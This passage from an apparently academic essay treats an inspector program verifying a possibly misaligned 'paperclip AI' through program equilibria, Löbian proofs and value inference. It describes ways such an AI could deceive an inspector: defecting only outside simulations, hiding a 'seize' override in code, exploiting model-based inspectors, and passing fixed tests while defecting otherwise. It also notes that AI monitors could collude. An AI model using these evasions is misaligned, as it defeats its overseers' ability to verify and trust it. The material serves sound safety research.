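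The calculation assumes that the candidate's program can't distinguish a simulation from the real game. On the shared computer, the program receives the same input in both. If it could read a clock or count how many simulations it was inside, it could cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game.

### More players and shared randomness

Oesterheld's program may never finish running when there are three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − e, new simulations can start faster than old ones end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that for e below 1/2, the chance of ever finishing is at most e/(1 − e), which is one in nine when e = 0.1.

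They solve this by having each program set at the start how deep its simulations will go. All the programs receive the same sequence of random numbers, and the position of the first number below e sets the depth. At depth zero, a program acts without simulating anyone. Otherwise it runs every program, including itself, on shortened copies of the sequence. Those runs have smaller depths, so the process has to end. Many of the runs are duplicates, so the programs store and reuse results. Without this, the average running time is infinite for e below 1/2, even though every run finishes.

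With shared randomness, these programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give every player more than its threat point. Without it, some agreements can't be sustained, as Cooper and colleagues show with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, but one lawyer alone can't stop a defector. Suppose one pirate defects at random three times out of four. The other two run separate simulations with separate random numbers, so often only one of them catches the defection and hires a lawyer. The defector averages more than 10 however the others try to punish it. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that work only by simulation can't sustain full cooperation here without shared randomness, provided that no program punishes the others by refusing to finish.

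This problem does not affect how S is divided. Cooper and colleagues prove that separate random numbers are enough when each player's payoff is the sum of one contribution from each player's move. The payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 have this form, since cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, whatever the other does.

### Working from incomplete or uncertain information

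In all these results, each program receives the other's complete text. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, instead give each program only a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might have submitted. This is the ordinary program game if the distribution identifies the true program, and the original Prisoner's Dilemma if the distribution is the same whatever the opponent submits. In experiments between these extremes, they found that more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. They consider this a potential danger because AI systems that are supposed to check one another could use the same information to collude.

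An inspector could also have a language model read the candidate's program and predict its move. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested this in 2025 on 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

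Suppose the inspector's program cooperates if such a model predicts cooperation and defects otherwise, and the model is right with probability a whichever move the candidate makes. The program then cooperates with probability a if the candidate cooperates, and with probability 1 − a if it defects. Cooperating is the better move for the candidate if the difference, 2a − 1, is more than one half, so a has to be above 75 per cent. An accuracy of 88 per cent would be enough, but that figure is an average over programs from a public library, and a candidate could look for a program that the model misjudges. In the same paper's repeated games, agents instructed to deceive did not score much better than their opponents, but those agents were language models rather than a superhuman adversary with billions of paperclips at stake.

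### One move in one game

If the texts match, the inspector knows that the candidate's submitted program will return "cooperate" in this game, against this opponent. If the inspector's program ran the candidate's and got "cooperate", the inspector knows the result of one run on one input with one set of random numbers. The equilibrium argument gives a reason to expect the same move in the actual game if the candidate wants the higher payoff. Neither check shows what the candidate would do when dividing a hundred times as much S.

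Text comparison can't reveal the candidate's values, because it succeeds only if humanity and the paperclip AI submit exactly the same program. Someone reading the two files could not tell which came from the side that cares about the four billion people. Earning 2 instead of 1 is reason enough for the paperclip AI to submit its copy.

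## Checking a promise by mathematical proof

The inspector's program can also try to prove what the candidate's program will do. Such a proof concerns a semantic property, meaning a property of the program's behavior rather than its text, so changing a comment makes no difference. A theorem from mathematical logic shows that two programs trying to prove things about each other don't fall into the endless loop that occurs when two programs run each other.

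### A language for proofs about programs

Researchers in this area usually work with Peano arithmetic, a short list of axioms about counting, adding and multiplying whole numbers. The axioms also include the principle of induction: if something is true of 0, and is true of n + 1 whenever it is true of n, then it is true of every whole number.

Axioms about numbers can describe programs because a program's text is a file, and a file can be read as one very long number. Each step of a computation turns some numbers into others by a fixed rule. "The candidate's program returns 'cooperate' when it receives the inspector's program" can therefore be written as an extremely long statement about whole numbers.

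Proofs are texts, so they can also be encoded as numbers, and "some number encodes a valid proof of A" is another statement about whole numbers. Logicians write this statement as □A, read as "it is provable that A". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes □A from the remark that a proof of A exists. A mathematician makes that remark from outside the system, whereas □A is a sentence that can appear in proofs within Peano arithmetic.

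In 1955, the logician Martin Löb published a theorem stating that if Peano arithmetic proves "if A is provable, then A", then it also proves A.

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "if A is provable, then A" only when it can prove A itself. This is surprising, since a proof ought to establish a truth. For example, if Peano arithmetic proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, it can't prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable. It therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

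Löb's theorem can be used more constructively on statements that would come true if someone proved them. Critch and colleagues mention the logician Raymond Smullyan's story of a cure that depends on the patient believing in it. Smullyan argued from Löb's theorem that the cure must work.

### Two FairBots

FairBot receives its opponent's program and cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent will cooperate with FairBot, and defects otherwise. Like CliqueBot, it has to refer to its own text, and it can use the same trick of storing its instructions in quotation marks.

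A proof that CooperateBot cooperates is short, so FairBot cooperates with it. No proof shows that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects. Two FairBots are the difficult case, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither is instructed to go first. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with the first solution, in an unpublished 2012 draft.

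Suppose the inspector and the candidate submit FairBots written in different programming languages. Let A be "the inspector's program cooperates" and B be "the candidate's program cooperates", and let the arrow mean "if … then". Barasz and colleagues set out the proof that both cooperate in five lines.

1. □A → B, and □B → A. The candidate's program cooperates if a proof of A exists, and the inspector's program cooperates if a proof of B exists. Peano arithmetic can establish both facts from the programs' instructions.
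2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). Anyone with a proof of the joint statement can turn it into a proof of either part.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. Line 4 has the form "if it is provable, then it is true", so Löb's theorem applies.

Peano arithmetic therefore proves that both programs cooperate. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both do cooperate. Researchers call this Löbian cooperation.

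The surprising step in line 5 relies on Löb's theorem, whose proof Critch and colleagues outline for two programs of this kind. Let Ψ be the sentence "if this sentence is provable, both programs cooperate". Suppose that Ψ is provable. Then "Ψ is provable" is also provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that arithmetic can describe. Ψ and "Ψ is provable" together yield a proof that both programs cooperate, and such a proof makes them cooperate. So if Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate. That is what Ψ states, so this reasoning proves Ψ. Ψ is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate.

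A parallel argument for mutual defection fails at its first step, which would be to prove in Peano arithmetic that if the inspector's program provably defects, then the candidate's program defects. The candidate's program defects only if there is no proof that the inspector's program cooperates. A proof that the inspector's program defects rules out such a proof only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

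FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will cooperate. If its proof system is sound, meaning that everything the system proves is true, the opponent does cooperate, so FairBot is unexploitable. This also makes two FairBots a program equilibrium. When the inspector submits FairBot, the candidate gets 2 if its program provably cooperates and 1 if it defects. If the program would cooperate but Peano arithmetic can't prove it, FairBot defects and the candidate gets 0.

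The two FairBots don't have to use the same proof system, as long as both systems can prove everything in a common core strong enough for the argument. In an extreme example from Barasz and colleagues, one program adds to Peano arithmetic the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the other adds the axiom that it is inconsistent, and they still cooperate. But the axiom of inconsistency is false, and a FairBot that relies on it is no longer safe. The paperclip AI could submit a program that cooperates only if Peano arithmetic proves that 0 = 1. That program always defects, but the FairBot with the false axiom can prove that it cooperates, so this FairBot cooperates and gets 0.

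### PrudentBot and the stronger proof system

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot but could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues treat this as a real fault. They imagine someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put that person in hospital, which would give it a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't mutate. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody would infect their friends to repay a virus for not mutating. Oesterheld questions whether the same behaviour is a serious flaw in his simulating program, and his doubt applies here too.

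PrudentBot, the alternative that Barasz and colleagues propose, cooperates only if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and a stronger system proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets a payoff of 3.

The stronger system, PA+1, is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot needs it to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But an inconsistent system proves everything, so if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot. A proof that FairBot defects therefore has to rule out inconsistency. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has that as an axiom. If PrudentBot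 used Peano arithmetic for both checks, it would defect against FairBot and against copies of itself.

When the DefectBot check uses PA+1, Peano arithmetic can prove that FairBot passes it. That leaves only the cooperation check, so line 1 of the earlier proof holds for PrudentBot and FairBot, and the other four lines follow. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason.

The table shows what each row's program earns, including what it earns against a version of itself with a changed comment.

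| | DefectBot | CooperateBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Itself, with a changed comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An inspector can get PrudentBot's results only by checking how its opponent treats a third party. FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with a program like PrudentBot, so a program that checks only how its opponent treats it can't tell them apart. Barasz and colleagues prove that any such program that provably cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot. Their proof covers what they call modal agents, which decide only by what they can prove about an opponent's moves and use nothing else in its code.

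PrudentBot needs a small change to handle opponents that randomise. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, relaxes the check that the opponent defects against DefectBot, so that the opponent only has to defect with at least some minimum probability. His own simulating program cooperates with probability e without running a simulation, even against DefectBot. If e is 0.1, it defects against DefectBot with probability 0.9, so PrudentBot cooperates with it as long as the minimum is no higher than 0.9.

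### Why no program is best against every opponent

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in every column of the table, but no program can do best against every opponent. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Any other program that defects against this opponent gets 3, and X gets at most 1. An opponent can punish or reward any feature of another program's code, including the spelling of its variable names.

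In a contest restricted to modal agents, no opponent can punish a program for how its code is written, but some can still punish it for how it behaves. Barasz and colleagues show that if two modal agents ever behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. TrollBot defects against PrudentBot because PrudentBot sensibly defects against DefectBot.

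Whether a program is safe can also depend on which opponents it might meet. JustBot cooperates if it proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot, rather than with JustBot itself. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because modal agents can't treat it differently from FairBot. But a program that compares source code can exploit JustBot by cooperating only with an exact copy of FairBot, because JustBot will then cooperate with it while it defects.

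A modal agent can also be too weak to recognise a willing partner. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of programs called WaitFairBot, each with a number K, that cooperate only if a tower of K increasingly strong proof systems is consistent. An opponent can prove that one of these programs will cooperate only by reasoning in a system strong enough to prove that consistency. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough.

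Barasz and colleagues suspect that PrudentBot is good enough in practice, because they don't expect a TrollBot to arise naturally. This seems less reassuring when the candidate is a paperclip AI that has read the inspector's program and can choose its own program. It has no reason to submit a TrollBot, since it would lose paperclips by punishing PrudentBot, but threatening to submit one might help it bargain.

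### Proofs of limited length

FairBot, as defined so far, cannot be run. If no proof exists, its search never ends, and no general procedure can determine when it should stop. A practical version has to limit the length of the proofs it considers.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) analyses a FairBot that considers only proofs of up to k characters. Its cooperation with a copy of itself is no longer obvious even to someone who knows Löb's theorem, because the proof must also fit within the limit. Critch's version of the theorem concerns a statement p(k) that depends on the limit k. Suppose the proof system can show, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Then p(k) is true for every k above some threshold, and the system can prove this.

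The proof can fit because one general argument covers every large limit k, and its length doesn't depend on k. Applying it to a particular limit roughly doubles its length and adds the digits needed to write that limit. If the general proof took a million characters, for example, the version for a limit of ten million would take a little over two million. The limit grows much faster than its number of digits, so any sufficiently large limit leaves enough room.

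Critch's result applies to any two programs that cooperate when they find a short enough proof that the other will, provided that each allows longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. The two programs can have different proof-length limits and quite different code.

Critch and colleagues call the length-limited FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They also define its mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. For large limits, two copies of DUPOC cooperate and two copies of CUPOD defect, even though CUPOD seems friendlier because it cooperates by default and never defects against a program that cooperates with it.

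Löb's theorem explains both results. Because a proof that CUPOD defects against its copy would make CUPOD defect, the theorem implies that such a proof exists.

Critch and his co-authors report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, over several talks, what two DUPOCs would do when playing each other. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% wrongly predicted that the proof search would run out and both programs would defect. Critch had earlier reported that he and all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked had either answered wrongly or given a bad argument for the right answer. These polls were informal, but they suggest that an inspector shouldn't rely on an expert's first reading of even a few lines of self-referential code.

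The limit matters in simple cases too. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits in 10 characters. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects. The paperclip AI could exploit CUPOD at any fixed limit by submitting a program that defects but is too complicated for a proof of that length to show it.

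Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for human institutions. Two organisations may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If they then open their records, each may become confident that the other will defect, and so defect itself. Critch and colleagues suggest that an organisation about to reveal its inner workings should first adopt the DUPOC rule of cooperating once it knows that the other side will. This is an analogy, since people don't search for proofs in Peano arithmetic.

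### The cost of searching and the reward for readable code

The simplest way to search for a proof is to try every string of characters in alphabetical order and check each one, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10^100 strings of 50 characters, and 50 characters is too short for any interesting proof.

The search can be far quicker if the program tries likely proofs first, and the theorem about two DUPOCs holds whatever the order of the search. Critch and colleagues point out that the two programs finish in a fraction of a second if both start with the published proof that they cooperate. A candidate could also hand over a proof along with its program, so that the inspector's program would only need to check it. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DUPOCs could reach mutual cooperation on an ordinary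 home computer with existing proof software. It is an open question how much the two could differ in their details before the search became impractical.

The theorems show that a large enough limit exists, but nobody has calculated how large it must be. Levine lists finding the minimum for a specific proof system as an open problem for mathematicians, and asks whether it grows only polynomially with the length of the two programs' descriptions. Until someone finds it, an inspector who submits DUPOC with a limit of a billion characters can be sure that it is unexploitable, but not that it will cooperate with its own copy.

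The limit on the proof search also gives the paperclip AI, as the candidate, a selfish reason to submit a short, plain program. If the inspector submits DUPOC, the candidate earns 2 with a program that DUPOC can prove will cooperate, and 1 with a program that defects. If the candidate's program would cooperate but its code is too convoluted for a proof within the limit, DUPOC defects. The inspector then earns 3 and the candidate earns 0, which is less than it would have earned by defecting.

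Critch and colleagues add that DUPOC cooperates with any program that reliably rewards readable cooperation in others, thereby rewarding it. They ask under what conditions a population that contains some DUPOCs would evolve until every member rewarded readable cooperation, which is also an open problem.

These results can extend to programs that act randomly. Critch and colleagues describe a DUPOC that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. Two copies with large search limits both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 95%.

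### The contest between DUPOC and CUPOD

Critch and colleagues could not determine what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, but they conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they make opposite moves. But the symmetry might not hold inside the proof system, where a proof about one move might be slightly longer than the matching proof about the other.

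Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in November 2026 by building a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. The system adds two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each move, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

Swapping the moves everywhere in DUPOC's code turns it into CUPOD, and vice versa, so when the two play each other, one must cooperate and the other defect. Since DUPOC is unexploitable, it is the one that defects. This holds for every proof limit, so the inspector would get 3 from submitting DUPOC against a candidate's CUPOD, and the candidate would get 0. The result is specific to this proof system, though the system is a natural choice here.

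Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the earlier paper by Critch and colleagues, which states that a program called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". In formal logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", and this would make DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID, which was designed to guard against exploitation, therefore defects against every program, as DefectBot does, once its proof-search limit is large enough.

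Errors like this are a good reason to have a machine check the arguments. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. The work took about two months and produced around 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude models. Lean checks every theorem, so readers don't have to trust the agents. They do have to trust Lean itself, the logic library underneath, and ten basic definitions, which fix what a program is and how to measure a proof's length. The Lean version settles 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs.

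The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about how long a proof that a search has failed must be. For example, suppose a program looks for a proof, within k characters, that it will defect against its own copy, and cooperates if it finds one. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof's conclusion would be false, which is impossible in a sound system. So it finds nothing and defects. The true statement "this program defects" therefore has no proof within k characters, because the search would have found it. A proof that a search has failed can thus be longer than the search's own limit.

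This affects PrudentBot, because its DefectBot check often requires a proof that the opponent's own search fails. The unlimited version handles this by moving to PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues explain that with limited proofs, only the limit can be raised. They built a PrudentBot that uses the same limit for both checks. Nobody knows whether the proof it needs to cooperate with DUPOC, or even with its own copy, fits within that limit. Barasz and colleagues had expected length-limited programs to reproduce all their theorems with the right settings. That may still be possible if the two checks have different limits.

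### Proofs about a partly hidden opponent

All these proofs assume that the inspector's program has the candidate's exact text. Duclaux and colleagues adapt DUPOC for cases where it has only a probability distribution over possible opponents. The adapted program adds up the probabilities of the opponents it can prove will cooperate, and cooperates if the total reaches a chosen level, which they call caution. If the candidate's program is DUPOC with probability 0.7 and DefectBot with probability 0.3, a program with caution 0.6 cooperates and one with caution 0.8 defects.

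This version is no longer unexploitable. The proofs about the listed programs may be correct, but the candidate may have submitted a different one.

Duclaux and colleagues tested a library of eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, CooperateBot and DefectBot, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available information removes. This information reflected how similar two programs are in either behavior or code. For each level of transparency and caution, they calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common.

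Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. When programs had a caution of 0.8 and information about behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Less cautious programs needed less transparency. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. Below the threshold, populations settled on mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

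The exact thresholds probably don't generalize well to other settings, because they come from eight short programs. They also depend on the assumption that proofs of failed searches don't fit within the limit. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but no longer through a single threshold.

In the same paper, Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general result about when inspection fails. Suppose each side can always replace its program with one that the opponent can't distinguish from the original and that makes whatever move its author wants. Reading each other's programs then adds nothing, and without randomisation the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which here means mutual defection. An inspector that sees only the answers to a fixed list of test questions can be in this position, because a program can pass the test and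 still defect on any other input.

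## Finding what an agent values in its code

A proof that the candidate's program will cooperate doesn't show why it cooperates. The reason matters when the two sides face a situation that no promise covers, and an inspector can try to find that reason in the source code. The easiest place to look is an objective that the program stores openly.

### Reading a stored objective

Suppose the candidate hands over a program that makes all of its decisions. In simplified form, it looks like this:

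```
weight = 1

utility(outcome):
    return outcome.paperclips + weight * outcome.lives

choose(moves):
    return the move m with the highest utility(predict(m))
```

The routine "predict" returns the outcome the program expects from a move, "utility" turns that outcome into a score, and "choose" picks the move with the best score. Lives are counted in billions. With a weight of 1, cooperating scores 4 and defecting scores 3 if the inspector cooperates, and they score 3 and 2 if the inspector defects, so the inspector seems to have found a candidate that cares about human lives.

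*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) studies the same situation with a human tester and a robot. Under its definition, a robot is aligned if every course of action that is best by its own reward function (the score it tries to maximize) is also best by the human's. If the robot is rational and its reward function is a weighted sum of features that the human also knows, the tester only needs to ask for the weights to determine whether it is aligned. The inspector here can read the weight in the code, but can't tell from the code whether the weight has anything to do with the candidate's decisions.

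The program might never use its "utility" function. If the last line scored moves by "predict(m).paperclips", the function would still be in the file, but nothing would call it. A less obvious version calls the function but uses the result only to break ties. The inspector can test for this by changing the weight from 1 to 0 and rerunning the program. The honest program switches from cooperating to defecting. If nothing changes, the weight plays no part in this decision. The test covers only the decisions that the inspector tries, so the inspector also has to trace every path through the code that leads to a move.

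Other code might override the objective. One extra line could return "seize" whenever more than a hundred units of S are at stake, and the program would still follow its stated utility function in every smaller deal. An override can also look like routine code. Many programs contain a time limit that returns a default answer when a calculation takes too long. If the default is "seize", the candidate seizes the S whenever the calculation exceeds the limit.

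The third failure is harder to catch by reading the code because it concerns what the symbols stand for. The routine that supplies the number in "outcome.lives" might estimate how many people are alive, or it might count the names in a register. If it counts names, the candidate could raise its score by adding names without curing anyone. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong discusses such labels in the essay *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*. An inspector's conclusions shouldn't change if someone swaps the names of two modules, so Armstrong would work out what each module does from its activity in other circumstances. For example, a module that always retrieves memories of similar objects is probably making comparisons.

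The tests with scrambled names in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* showed that names matter less when the aim is only to predict a move. But predicting a move without them doesn't reveal whether a quantity counts people or entries in a register. A proof about the program's text can establish that the program maximises a certain number, but the inspector needs evidence about the world outside the program to establish that the number tracks living people.

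### Two programs with the same conduct

Studying what a program does, instead of its stored objective, may not avoid these problems, because programs with different objectives can behave identically. For example, SelfBot and SumBot differ in one line of code. SelfBot scores an outcome by its own payoff, while SumBot scores it by the sum of both players' payoffs.

Both programs choose between always defecting and following JustBot's rule, which is to cooperate if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise to defect. Each program calculates what the two rules would earn against FairBot, picks the better one, and follows it against every opponent.

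FairBot can prove that a program following JustBot's rule will cooperate with it, so this rule gives both players 2, while constant defection gives both players 1. SelfBot therefore compares 2 with 1, SumBot compares 4 with 2, and both adopt JustBot's rule. From then on they make the same move against every opponent. SelfBot cooperates because that raises its own payoff, while SumBot also counts the inspector's gains.

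Suppose the deal changes so that only the candidate has a choice, because the inspector has already left the extra S alone. The same two lines of code now lead to different moves.

| Situation | Option | SelfBot's score | SumBot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides choose, against FairBot | JustBot's rule | 2 | 4 |
| | Always defect | 1 | 2 |
| Only the candidate chooses | Leave the extra S | 2 | 4 |
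| | Seize it | 3 | 3 |

SelfBot seizes the S and SumBot leaves it. An inspector that had read the line about payoffs could have seen this coming.

Barasz and colleagues conclude that modal agents, including FairBot and PrudentBot, always treat behaviourally equivalent programs alike. Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if, for every opponent, Peano arithmetic proves that they make the same move. A modal agent is defined by one logical formula and a fixed, finite list of simpler test programs. The formula's inputs are statements about how the opponent treats the modal agent and each program on the list, and the formula can use only what is provable about those statements. Replacing the opponent with a behaviourally equivalent program changes none of these inputs, so it can't change the output.

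SelfBot and SumBot meet the definition because Peano arithmetic can easily prove that 2 is greater than 1 and 4 is greater than 2. It also matters that both programs check how the opponent treats FairBot. If each checked how the opponent treated the program itself, an opponent that compared program texts could cooperate with SumBot but not SelfBot, and the two programs would respond differently to it.

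The theorem also explains why a changed comment doesn't affect FairBot's decision, which is an advantage. Programs that compare texts, such as CliqueBot, aren't modal agents. A program that cooperated only with SumBot's exact text would distinguish SumBot from SelfBot, but it would also defect against a copy of SumBot with an extra space. Checking an agent's values requires detecting the line about payoffs and ignoring the space, and neither modal agents nor text comparison can do both.

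PrudentBot also tests how the opponent treats DefectBot. Because this test concerns a third party, it gives PrudentBot some information about the opponent's disposition. SelfBot and SumBot both pass by defecting against DefectBot, so PrudentBot cooperates with both.

A designer could add more test programs but would have to list them in advance, and a candidate can behave differently in a case the list omits. The deal in which only the candidate chooses can't be on any such list, because every statement the formula uses concerns moves in the original Prisoner's Dilemma. Barasz and colleagues raise the possibility of agents that reason about all opponents at once, such as one that would cooperate only with a program that provably cooperates with it and is provably unexploitable by anyone. They leave open whether such agents are tractable to study. Even this wider test would not separate SelfBot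 from SumBot, because the two treat every opponent the same way.

Programs written with different aims often do look different. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* compared agents told simply to maximise their score, agents told to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and agents told to deceive where it helped. Only the agents told to deceive wrote feints into their programs, and they also attempted exploitation most often. Direct imitation of the opponent came mainly from the agents told to avoid deception. These are average rates over many programs from one language model. An inspector who finds a feint has reason to be suspicious, but a program without feints is weak evidence that its author means well, because a selfish author can also see that such a program scores well.

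### Goals that fit the same conduct

In the loosest sense, an agent values whatever best explains its behaviour. Machine learning researchers call the search for such explanations inverse reinforcement learning. They describe the behaviour as a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation, and look for a reward function that the policy would maximise.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal, and found that there are always many. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, because all policies then earn the same reward.

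Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding 10 to each, leaves the agent's preferences as they were. Other differences are less trivial. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a result that an observer can identify rewards from expert conduct only up to a potential, meaning an arbitrary number Φ attached to each state of the world. Suppose that at every step the agent receives an extra Φ for the state it is in and pays back β times the Φ of the state it moves to, where β is the factor by which it discounts the next step. The extra rewards over time are

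Φ(s₀) − βΦ(s₁) + βΦ(s₁) − β²Φ(s₂) + β²Φ(s₂) − …

Everything cancels except Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, so the agent's best policy stays the same. Observing the agent longer in the same world can't reveal whether the extra rewards exist.

In a game, the other player's behavior is part of the agent's environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) proves that an observer who only sees an agent face one fixed strategy may be unable to work out a good strategy against it, even with unlimited data. In one example, rangers misjudge what poachers want and so patrol badly. The proposed remedy is for the observer to vary its own strategy, choosing the variations that will reveal the most. The observer's loss then shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of interactions, so quadrupling the interactions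 roughly halves it.

This guarantee depends on Bergerault and colleagues' assumption that the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(η × reward), where η is a positive number that measures how reliably it picks the better action. For a candidate that values a billion lives as much as w paperclips, cooperating in the division of S beats defecting by 2w − 1, whatever the inspector does. The odds that it cooperates are therefore e^(η(2w − 1)) to 1. If the inspector runs many copies of the candidate and 73 per cent cooperate, it learns that η(2w − 1) = 1. Many candidates satisfy that equation, including one with a negative η, which tends to pick whichever action it likes less.

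| Candidate | w | η | Cooperates over the S | Gives up 2 paperclips to save 2 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humane but careless | 1 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
| Barely humane, very careful | 0.55 | 10 | 73% | 0.01% |
| Indifferent to people, perverse | 0 | −1 | 73% | 88% |

Changing the inspector's strategy in this dilemma would reveal nothing, because 2w − 1 doesn't depend on it. A different choice, such as the one in the last column, distinguishes all three candidates. But the inspector can combine the two observations only if the same η describes the candidate's reasoning in both.

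Without some such assumption the inference collapses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent an agent as a reward function plus a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into conduct, including all the agent's biases and mistakes. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The proof takes one line, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy regardless. If the candidate leaves the extra S alone, for instance, all of these explanations fit:

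| Planner | Reward for leaving the S | Reward for seizing it | Why the candidate leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | It wants to leave the S |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | It wants to seize the S and always acts against its wishes |
| Fixed rule: ignores rewards | 0 | 0 | It wants nothing and follows its rule |

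The same trick works for a policy that covers every situation, so watching the candidate in more situations doesn't help. This is worse than the ambiguity Ng and Russell found, because an observer can largely remove theirs by watching an agent act optimally in enough different worlds.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the anti-rational explanation is almost exactly as simple as the planner and reward function it reverses, though it sounds absurd and most people would reject it as needlessly complicated. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description, and turning a planner and reward function into their opposites takes only a couple of minus signs. The other two explanations in the table are also very short to write down for anyone who already has the policy.

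Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a human being would be longer than these degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is qualitative, and critics have objected that a full account of human biases may be long and still be the shortest way to generate human conduct. They add that similar reasoning would count against using simplicity to find the laws of physics, since "whatever happened was bound to happen" is also a degenerate theory that fits all the data. The objection is a good one against the claim about length, but it does less to help an inspector choose between the pair with reversed signs. At most a few characters separate the candidate in which the agent wants people to live from the one in which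 it wants them to die.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are judgements about what counts as reasonable thinking or a plausible goal and cannot come from observation. Brown and colleagues make one such assumption, that the robot is rational, and show that a tester who designs the test environments can then verify alignment across an infinite family of environments by examining the robot's policy in just two.

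### How much the code settles

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes an observer who knows the agent's policy perfectly. Running the agent's source code on more inputs only brings an inspector closer to that knowledge. If having the code gives the inspector an advantage over such an observer, the advantage must come from the code's internal structure.

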